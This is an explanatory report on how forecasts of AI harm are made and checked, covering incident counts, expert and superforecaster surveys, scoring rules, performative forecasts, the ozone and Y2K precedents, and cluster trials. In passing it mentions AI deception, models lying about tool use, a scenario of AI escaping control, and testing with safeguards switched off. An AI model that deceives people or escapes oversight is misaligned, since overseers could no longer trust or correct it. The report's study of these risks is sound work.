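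Harm also need not grow at the same rate as the horizon. If an attack takes an expert 20 hours, raising the horizon from two hours to four may make little difference, while raising it from 15 to 30 may make a large one. After that, the number of attacks may depend on how many people want to carry them out or how quickly victims repair their systems. Slow adoption at work can similarly delay effects on jobs. Capability can therefore grow smoothly while harm stays low for years and then rises suddenly, or never rises if defenders use the time well. This makes a horizon more useful for deciding when defences should be ready than for predicting how much damage will occur.

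### When more reports look like more harm

Forecasters could extrapolate harm directly instead of inferring it from capabilities. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of events in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and it recorded 233 incidents for 2024. A team at a forecasting hackathon fitted a curve to the database's counts and predicted 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, which means doubling every 17 to 23 months over five years.

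The curve shows recorded incidents, which depend on how many incidents occur and what share of them is recorded. If incidents double and the recorded share triples, the count rises sixfold. The count would also rise sixfold if the number of incidents stayed the same and the recorded share rose sixfold. A law that requires companies to report incidents could raise the count while reducing the harm.

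The team let its curve steepen around 2021, when counts jumped. The jump may partly reflect the database's opening to the public in November 2020. Contributors have since been able to add incidents as they happen, but they had to find earlier ones in old news stories. One person compiled about half of all the reports, so a change in that person's interests or free time could also alter the trend.

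The team tested its method by predicting incidents for 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data. In 2024, when recorded incidents surged, the method did much better than a simple average of recent years, but it didn't beat the average every year. Even perfect results would have shown only that the method could predict the database's growth. To get closer to the real trend in incidents, researchers could search the same newspapers in the same way for every year and divide the incidents they find by the number of people using AI. They would still miss harms that never make the news, such as a gradual increase in loneliness.

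## Expert panels on the likelihood of AI harms

Researchers cannot extrapolate from past cases when a catastrophe has never happened, so they ask people to estimate its probability. Two large efforts reported results in 2026. An MIT study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and a Forecasting Research Institute survey compared AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used a three-round Delphi method. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers with anonymous explanations, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 answered in all three rounds.

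Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with each point standing for a 1% chance of that level of harm by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming no new precautions against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table shows the average chance experts gave to catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

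| Risk | No new precautions (95% interval) | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | At least 5% |

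Without new precautions, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average likelihood of at least 10%. With them, only five risks reached that level: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No average fell below 5%. The study didn't specify the precautions, so experts may have imagined quite different ones.

These averages are means, so a few very high estimates can raise them. If nine experts say 5% and one says 65%, the mean is 11% but the median is 5%. This matters because Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

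The experts were also specialists in AI risk, and they rated the risks they knew best. Someone who studies AI weapons probably chose the subject because they think it's dangerous. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be unusually concerned.

The category "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three biggest concerns, but twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that the severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including privacy breaches and property damage, but has no entry for loneliness or mental illness.

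### What counts as a catastrophe

In the MIT study, harm was catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as "global democratic collapse". MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any of the ten kinds of harm reached, so a purely financial loss could count as catastrophic.

The thresholds are far from equivalent. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes $100 billion comparable to fewer than 8,000 deaths. The financial threshold was $10 billion until a pilot test showed that some risks already cost more than that each year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap, because "severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose.

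The MIT study's question covered harm over five years, so an expert could reasonably have added up many small losses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. AI contributes to only some of this crime, but a "catastrophe" in the MIT study could still be the total of many separate crimes.

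Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below it. Yet they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable and require action under many risk frameworks. That argument needs a firmer definition of catastrophe than the scale provides, since a regulator might reasonably tolerate a higher chance of losing $100 billion than of losing a million lives.

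### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly. In the second survey, in 2025, the panel included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (*Wave 2*, 2025). The ninth survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about major harms.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

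Another question concerned a global catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people alive, or about 800 million, within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Event | Who estimated it | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
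| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | MIT experts (mean) | 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Institute's experts (median) | 2031 | About 16% |
| The same | Institute's experts (median) | 2050 | 62% |
| AI-caused deaths of over 10% of people, slow progress | Institute's experts (median) | 2030 | 0.08% |
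| The same, rapid progress | Institute's experts (median) | 2030 | 1% |

The 16% figure was calculated by multiplying the 62% probability that the event ever happens by the 25% probability experts gave that it would happen by 2031 if it happens at all (0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16).

Definitions help explain the difference between 21.5% and 0.08%, because the second event involves about 800 times as many deaths and can't be purely financial. They don't so easily explain why the MIT figure is also higher than 16%, since the institute's question has a much lower threshold, fifty deaths rather than a million, and covers AI-driven events of every kind. The MIT experts could count damage to democracy or privacy, and perhaps losses spread over many events, which would raise their figure. The use of means and the choice of experts probably contributed too.

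The institute's figures also show that superforecasters do not always worry less than AI experts, since they gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did. In an earlier project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%. Superforecasters and AI experts seem to differ most about the worst outcomes.

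Experts thought a global catastrophe by 2100 was 10% likely if AI progress is rapid and 2% likely if it is slow. At most one of these scenarios will occur, so nobody will be able to check the forecast for the other. The cybercrime forecasts are easier to test. Experts expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion by 2031 with slow progress, or $31 billion and $70 billion with rapid progress.

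Whether a forecast comes true can depend on small details of its wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

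The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. At first it mistakenly reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The two are different, because someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

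### Who thinks of the risks

The MIT experts rated 24 categories of risk drawn from a catalogue of 1,725 risks that other researchers had collected from 74 earlier frameworks. They therefore could not rate a harm that nobody had yet described.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents at writing such lists. The study covered four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers. It used the Futures Wheel, a method that starts with a product and traces what would follow from it, then what would follow from that, and finally what this would mean for society.

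Six GPT-4.1 mini agents did the exercise with attitudes ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". The researchers repeated it 30 times for each product. They also recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople, who worked individually. Of these 84 people, 36 could ask an AI for suggestions.

The agents produced an average of 27 distinct risks per run for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. Whole groups of people working without AI produced only 7 to 20 per product. Specialists reviewed a selection of the risks the agents produced and judged 93% to be systemic, meaning they would affect society widely. For people without AI, the share was usually 12% to 43%, but it was 100% for the experts who considered the assisted-death app.

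These percentages probably overstate the agents' advantage. The agents' instructions defined "systemic", and the specialists also had a definition, so a high score partly reflects skill at following instructions. The specialists who rated the agents' lists were also different from those who rated the people's lists.

The agents also made remote chains of events sound plausible. One of their griefbot risks was that "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation". If such a chain has three steps, each with a 50% chance, the whole chain has a 12.5% chance. Yet the specialists' average likelihood rating was at least 3.57 out of 5 for every product, including the imaginary app.

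The agents named no environmental harms and few technical ones, and they overlooked how people would use the products. Seven senior specialists who reviewed their lists added 19 risks. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and the message would never reach a school or the police. Another was electronic waste from discarded toys.

People working without AI missed political and economic risks entirely and concentrated on harm to individuals and relationships. The MIT experts put environmental harm and concentration of power among the five risks most likely to remain catastrophic after precautions. A list from people or AI agents alone might therefore have left out a risk the experts took very seriously, though a discussion of toys and griefbots is a narrow test. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and people for judgement. They also warn that language models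 mostly rearrange ideas people have already had, so both agents and people may miss a harm that nobody has imagined.

### Scoring a 5% forecast

Researchers commonly score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

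Suppose the true rate of some kind of harm is 5%. One forecaster says 5% on every question and another says 10%. Their average scores would be:

- for 5%, 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475
- for 10%, 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0500

The more accurate forecaster's score is better by an average of only 0.0025 per question. Someone who forecast 0% for every risk would average 0.0500, the same as someone who forecast twice the actual probability.

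Luck easily hides such a small lead. The 5% forecaster gains 0.0075 on the rival when the event does not occur and loses 0.0925 when it does, so the lead has a standard deviation of about 0.0218 per question. The standard error of the average lead is this figure divided by the square root of the number of questions. A lead of 0.0025 equals two standard errors after (2 × 0.0218 ÷ 0.0025)², or about 300, independent questions. Even then, the measured lead would be less than two standard errors about half the time.

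For a true rate *q* and a rival forecast *p*, the number of questions is 16*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ (*p* − *q*)². It rises quickly as events become rarer:

| True rate | Rival forecast, twice as high | Average lead per question | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0.09 | About 40 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.0025 | About 300 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | About 1,600 |
| 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.0000006 | About 20,000 |

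The MIT study has 24 questions with a five-year deadline. Repeating it every five years would take more than 60 years to produce 300 questions. The questions also aren't independent, because one AI-designed pathogen could count under several headings.

A forecast that is much too high is easier to detect. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, the expected number of catastrophes by 2030 is at least 2.1. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophes would be at most 11%, but if they all depended on the same few events, it could be close to 80%. The absence of catastrophe from six of the risks would therefore not be evidence against the panel, and its absence from all 24 might be only weak evidence. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated but didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

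### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of AI's abilities can now be checked against results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those 38 were about AI, and both the experts and the superforecasters had thought the actual results unlikely.

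| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. However, all four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so they are more like one large error than four separate ones. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

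Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat two simple baselines, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend baseline.

A later group predicted AI's abilities more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews forecasts from 421 respondents to an online survey, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

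| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
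| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts underestimated hacking ability and revenue, and overestimated public concern. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A similar question about persuasion has no answer because OpenAI abolished the category. These ratings are a company's judgement of what its model could do, so they can change without anyone having been harmed.

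More recent forecasts of capability again seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute's experts expected the best model's 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. It also reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

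In 2025 the panel's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next day. A 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 when the event happens, but one such event can't show that 10% was unreasonable. Some panellists had also given low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so their forecasts were partly about when a prize could be awarded.

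Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance, but they have overestimated AI's effects on people at least as often. They expected AI to help novices much more than it did in the 2025 laboratory trial, and the warnings about the 2024 elections were mostly exaggerated. A forecaster who corrects for underestimating capabilities could therefore still overestimate harm.

### From next year's questions to rare harms

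These panels would be more useful to governments if forecasters' accuracy on questions about the next year showed whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, and there are good reasons to hope it does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters remained accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so their success was not simply luck. Some of their habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened and revising their forecasts when the facts change, should help with any subject.

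Superforecasters seem to be revising their views. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed more than half of the gap between the groups. Near-term questions also overlap with the early steps towards a catastrophe. Someone who thought it almost impossible for AI to win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 may have expected AI in general to progress too slowly, and the same mistake could explain a low estimate of the danger.

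On the other hand, superforecasters learn by answering hundreds of questions and soon finding out whether they were right, and nobody gets that practice with catastrophes. Past frequencies are a good guide to whether a government will fall next year but are little help with an event that has no precedent. A forecaster who knows when a model will pass a test also doesn't know from that whether people will misuse it or whether defences will hold.

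The 2022 tournament offers the most direct evidence. Participants' short-term accuracy had essentially no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so neither side can claim to have the better forecasters. Skill may still carry over to long-term forecasts, because with only 38 questions and small differences between the experts and superforecasters, luck may have affected the rankings enough to hide a real connection.

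*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the Forecasting Research Institute will identify the panellists who were most accurate about AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. A repeated panel is well suited to this because it can collect many more answers than a single tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. They also note that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk, so more data may not resolve the disagreement.

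AI systems can now make short-term forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best systems are about level with superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions have answers so far, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. An AI system could forecast thousands of rare harms in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to wait years to learn which of them occurred.

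## Why forecasts of harm are hard to check

A forecast of harm can be hard to check even after its deadline has passed, because people may have acted on the forecast and prevented the harm, or stopped using the AI system it was about.

### Forecasts that prevent the harm

A self-defeating forecast turns out wrong because people act in response to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them.

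*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak above 50%, and distancing always works. No forecast can then be correct, because a forecast of 90% leads the government to prevent the outbreak, while a forecast of 10% leaves the outbreak unchecked.

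According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), three economists answered Morgenstern in 1954 by arguing that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Such a prediction exists if people respond gradually. Suppose a harm has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and the chance falls by 6 points for every 10 points in the published forecast. A forecast of 50% then lowers the chance by 30 points, to 50%, and is correct. But it doesn't show that the risk would be 80% without precautions, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to keep paying for them.

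OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour could easily turn out wrong because the company acted on them. If it had fixed the predicted rise in lying about tools before release, its best forecast would have counted as a miss.

The main remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives one probability if people act and another if they don't. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures for several levels of pollution. Publishing a conditional forecast doesn't make it wrong, provided that publication affects the outcome only by changing whether people take the named action. But nobody can check the probability for the case that doesn't happen, so a forecaster can misstate it without being caught.

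When forecasts determine which policy is chosen, the forecast for the rejected policy is never tested, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by lying about it. In an invented example, a ministry will choose whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk, and will pay the forecaster according to the Brier score, where lower is better. Policy A has a 30% chance of causing harm, and policy B a 90% chance. Honest forecasts lead the ministry to choose A, which gives the forecaster an expected score of 0.21. If the forecaster instead claims that A's risk is 99% and gives the honest 90% for B, the ministry chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent such problems. Paying the forecaster partly by how well the decision turns out can solve them under some conditions, but the ministry must then define what counts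 as a good outcome.

### Ozone and the year 2000

When a predicted harm doesn't appear, those who took precautions tend to claim credit, and critics tend to say nothing would have happened anyway. Scientists can largely settle this argument for the ozone layer.

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, first ran a model of the atmosphere with the measured amounts of ozone-destroying chemicals. The model closely reproduced the ozone layer that satellites observed. They then ran it as if production of these chemicals had grown by 3% a year after 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit it. In the second run, the Antarctic ozone hole was about 40% larger by 2013, and another hole opened over the Arctic in 2011. Sunburning radiation in the most populated parts of Australia and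 New Zealand was 8–12% stronger.

Chipperfield and colleagues assumed that, without the Montreal Protocol, ozone-depleting chemicals would have kept increasing by 3% a year, which nobody can verify. Some earlier studies had assumed uncontrolled growth for most of this century. Chipperfield and colleagues consider that unlikely because governments would probably have acted as the damage mounted. Their own scenario stops at 2013, which makes their assumption easier to believe.

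The year-2000 problem is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent an estimated $300–500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small American firms were unprepared, yet none of them suffered much. Even before 2000, there was evidence that the risk was small. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. No critical failures were reported that year, so Quiggin thinks the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

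*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) presents evidence that the danger was real. When a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's clocks forward to 1 January 2000, the reactor shut down. During a similar test at a Chrysler factory, nobody could get in or out. Some faults were not fixed in time. A laboratory system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

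Thomas says other people's work saved the late starters. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from at least a dollar per line of code to a few pennies. Italy therefore can't show what would have happened without any repairs. Quiggin replies that Australia could also have waited and copied others, but this would not have worked if every country had waited.

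| Evidence | Ozone layer | Year-2000 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the main response | Scientists had found the Antarctic hole | Scattered failures during the 1990s |
| Reproducing the harm | A model that matches measurements predicts much greater damage without the treaty | Setting clocks forward shut down real equipment |
| Places that did little | None, because countries share the atmosphere | Few serious failures, but they benefited from others' repairs |

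*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged American spending on Y2K necessary but called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It also reported that the predicted failure rate for chips built into equipment had fallen from 2–3% to 0.001% by late 1999. That correction alone suggests that the more alarming forecasts were far too high. Repairs to important systems probably prevented serious failures, but repairs to many other systems could have waited until something broke.

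None of these sources was neutral, since Thomas had led Deloitte's international year-2000 business, the committee had promoted the repairs, and Quiggin had predicted in print that the bug might never cause trouble.

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial, is the nearest AI equivalent to setting the clocks forward. Such a test can show which outputs the safeguards block, but not whether anyone would have used those outputs to cause harm.

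In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue that a team that foresees a harm and prevents it has succeeded, although its forecast was wrong "in a narrow predictive sense". They would instead assess how the team looked for harms and what it did about them. This avoids punishing people for successful prevention, but a careful process can still lead to wasted money. Many programmes to fix the year-2000 computer bug would have scored well by this standard whether or not all their spending was needed.

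### Nobody left to compare

To measure AI's effects, researchers need a comparison group that AI has not affected. Billions of people still don't use generative AI, but many of them are small children or have no internet access, so comparing them with users would mostly measure those differences. In the biology trial, four people in the control group used AI even though they were working on locked-down laptops.

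The best way to check a forecast of harm from a product is to take measurements before the product spreads and then release it to randomly chosen groups at different times. The groups still waiting serve as the comparison. But if the last group gets the product after six months, the trial can't measure an effect that takes two years to appear. Researchers also have to know in advance what to measure.

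AI companies have a related problem when they assess a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each model is only 10% riskier than the last, the risk is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

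A fixed limit on risk would prevent this. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, whatever the risk at other plants. An AI company would need to estimate its model's total risk to adopt such a limit, and the wide ranges in SaferAI's cyberattack estimates show how difficult that is.

### Effects that spread to other people

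Most trials randomly assign individuals, which works if one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. When it does, the effect on others is called a spillover. Zhao and colleagues' trial, for instance, could not show what would happen if whole groups of friends gave up AI together.

Spillovers can even make a harmful product look beneficial. Suppose a companion chatbot makes each user 2 points less lonely. But everyone at a school becomes 0.5 points lonelier for every 10% of its pupils who use the chatbot, because fewer people want to talk at lunch.

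| Pupils using the chatbot | Change in users' loneliness | Change in non-users' loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Half | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| All | +3 | – |

A trial that gives the chatbot to a random half of the pupils will find users 2 points less lonely than non-users. But both groups will be lonelier than before, and if the whole school adopts the chatbot, everyone will be 3 points lonelier.

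Researchers can detect a product's spillover onto other people by assigning whole schools, firms or towns at random (a cluster-randomised trial). If they also vary the share of people who get the product, they can separate its direct effect from the spillover. In the late 1990s, the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer compared Kenyan primary schools that received deworming drugs in different years. Children who didn't take the drugs also had fewer worms, because their schoolmates passed on fewer. A trial that randomised pupils within each school would have underestimated the benefit.

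These trials need many more people because pupils at the same school tend to be alike. If researchers study *m* pupils per school, they have to multiply the number of participants by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ measures how alike pupils at the same school are, from 0 (no more than any two pupils) to 1 (identical). Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group when researchers assign individuals. If they assign whole schools of 100 pupils and ρ = 0.05, they need 5.95 times as many, or 2,380 pupils per group, from 24 schools. Studying 1,000 pupils in each school would only reduce the number of schools per group to 21, so the researchers need more schools.

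Larger clusters capture more spillovers but are harder to find in sufficient numbers. Comparing individual firms, for instance, could make AI appear to create jobs when it has reduced them. If a firm that adopts AI hires ten people and takes so much business from a rival that the rival cuts 15 jobs, the adopter appears 25 jobs better off, although five jobs have been lost overall. Randomising towns would capture competition between local shops, but not between software companies that sell nationwide. For effects on a national election, the cluster is the whole country, so there is no equivalent cluster to use as a control.

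### Wording that fits any outcome

Some forecasts are also hard to check because nobody can say what would prove them wrong. Eric Schmidt, for example, predicted that the 2024 elections would be "a mess". Expert surveys have a milder version of this problem because their questions are often ambiguous, as *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) points out.

A forecast is easier to check if it names the event, the threshold, the deadline and the source that will be used to judge it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs a language model to write questions that are "clear, unambiguous, and resolvable". For example, "chatbots will cause widespread dependence" could become "by the end of 2028, at least 2% of adults in the national health survey will say they tried and failed to use chatbots less". Anyone could check the second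 version, though the government might drop the question from the survey. People might also truthfully give this answer without having suffered much harm.

Forecasts of catastrophe need tests that can be done before the catastrophe would happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses a dispute between the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Andreessen says that arguments about existential risk from AI have no testable content, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way in which an AI could escape control. A specific scenario is better than a vague one, but it helps little as a test unless it also predicts something that people would see before the catastrophe.

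Sarma and colleagues suggest such signs. For example, forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Cremer and Whittlestone propose asking experts to map which advances depend on which others, then watching for those that would make many others possible. They call these advances "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Their method is a prototype. An advance in capability can also occur without the predicted harm.

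### Choosing the method afterwards

Hindsight selection occurs when people who know the outcome choose which method, data or example to test. Dai and colleagues' alert about emotional reliance on ChatGPT is one case, because they chose the topic after it had become important.

Even honest researchers can make a useless warning method look effective when they test it on old data. Suppose they try 20 useless methods, each with an independent 10% chance of appearing to have predicted a known harm. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the researchers publish only that one, readers will think it works. Testing a language model's forecasts on past events adds another problem, since the model may have learned the outcomes from its training data.

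Recording forecasts in advance and leaving them unchanged is the best protection, as long as researchers publish the failures too. They should also include periods in which nothing happened, to see how often the method gives false alarms. Quiggin's scepticism about the year 2000 deserves more credit than most because he published it in 1998 and 1999, but one correct forecast isn't enough to distinguish good judgement from a habit of doubting every warning. When harms develop slowly, researchers must also wait years to check the forecasts.

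### Models replaced before the results arrive

If a harm takes 18 months to develop and a company replaces its model every six months, the person harmed will have used three models, and researchers can't easily tell which was responsible. Even Hong and colleagues' eight-week biology trial had a similar problem.

Forecasters can partly avoid this by predicting the effects of a feature that later models are likely to share. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly a chatbot was, so their results may apply to other friendly chatbots. But a feature's effect can depend on the rest of the product. Friendliness might have a larger effect in a model that remembers years of conversations, or a smaller one once people are used to friendly chatbots. So researchers have to repeat part of the trial with newer models to see whether the effect has changed.

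### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, city officials could easily have restricted cars but had little idea what cars would do to the city. By 1960 the traffic and pollution were obvious, but many residents could no longer get to work without a car.

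This makes the evidence dilemma worse, because a government that waits for proof may be able to do less about the harm by the time the proof arrives.

AI models are in some ways easier to change than roads. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o in a day, but by then the model had been available for 15 months and some users were deeply attached to it. Models that anyone can download are even harder to withdraw.

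Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, since people will make mistakes about them. Expanding a product's use in stages follows this advice, because a company can stop before millions of people depend on it. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest focusing on uses of AI that are close enough to release that people can influence them, but that have not yet had visible effects. This period may be short, and slow harms may not appear until it is over.

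### Lazar's defence of anticipation

Some critics think researchers should not try to anticipate a technology's effects at all. The philosopher Seth Lazar reviews their objections in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). He defends what he calls anticipatory ethics, which means identifying a new technology's ethical problems early enough to change the technology.

Some objections are moral. Researchers who warn about powerful AI have to accept some of what AI companies claim about their products, and so may help advertise those products. Warnings about the future may also draw attention away from people AI is harming now. Researchers who think only about the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the more likely futures in which society changes greatly but survives.

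Critics accuse forecasters of technological determinism, the belief that one can work out a technology's effects from its design alone. Lazar agrees that this is a common mistake. His example is the early warnings that the internet would trap everyone in political echo chambers, when its effects actually depended on how people used it. He also concedes that people are generally poor at predicting complex social events and that futurists seldom answer for their failures.

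Lazar replies that waiting is unsafe when harm can arrive before a remedy. New AI models can reach enormous numbers of people through a software update, and designers have to make choices about them anyway. He therefore recommends the narrower question of which harms and benefits would become more likely if AI gained a certain ability while institutions stayed roughly as they are. For example, he expects AI agents to strengthen large technology companies if those companies control the platforms the agents work on, but he does not predict that this will be the overall result.

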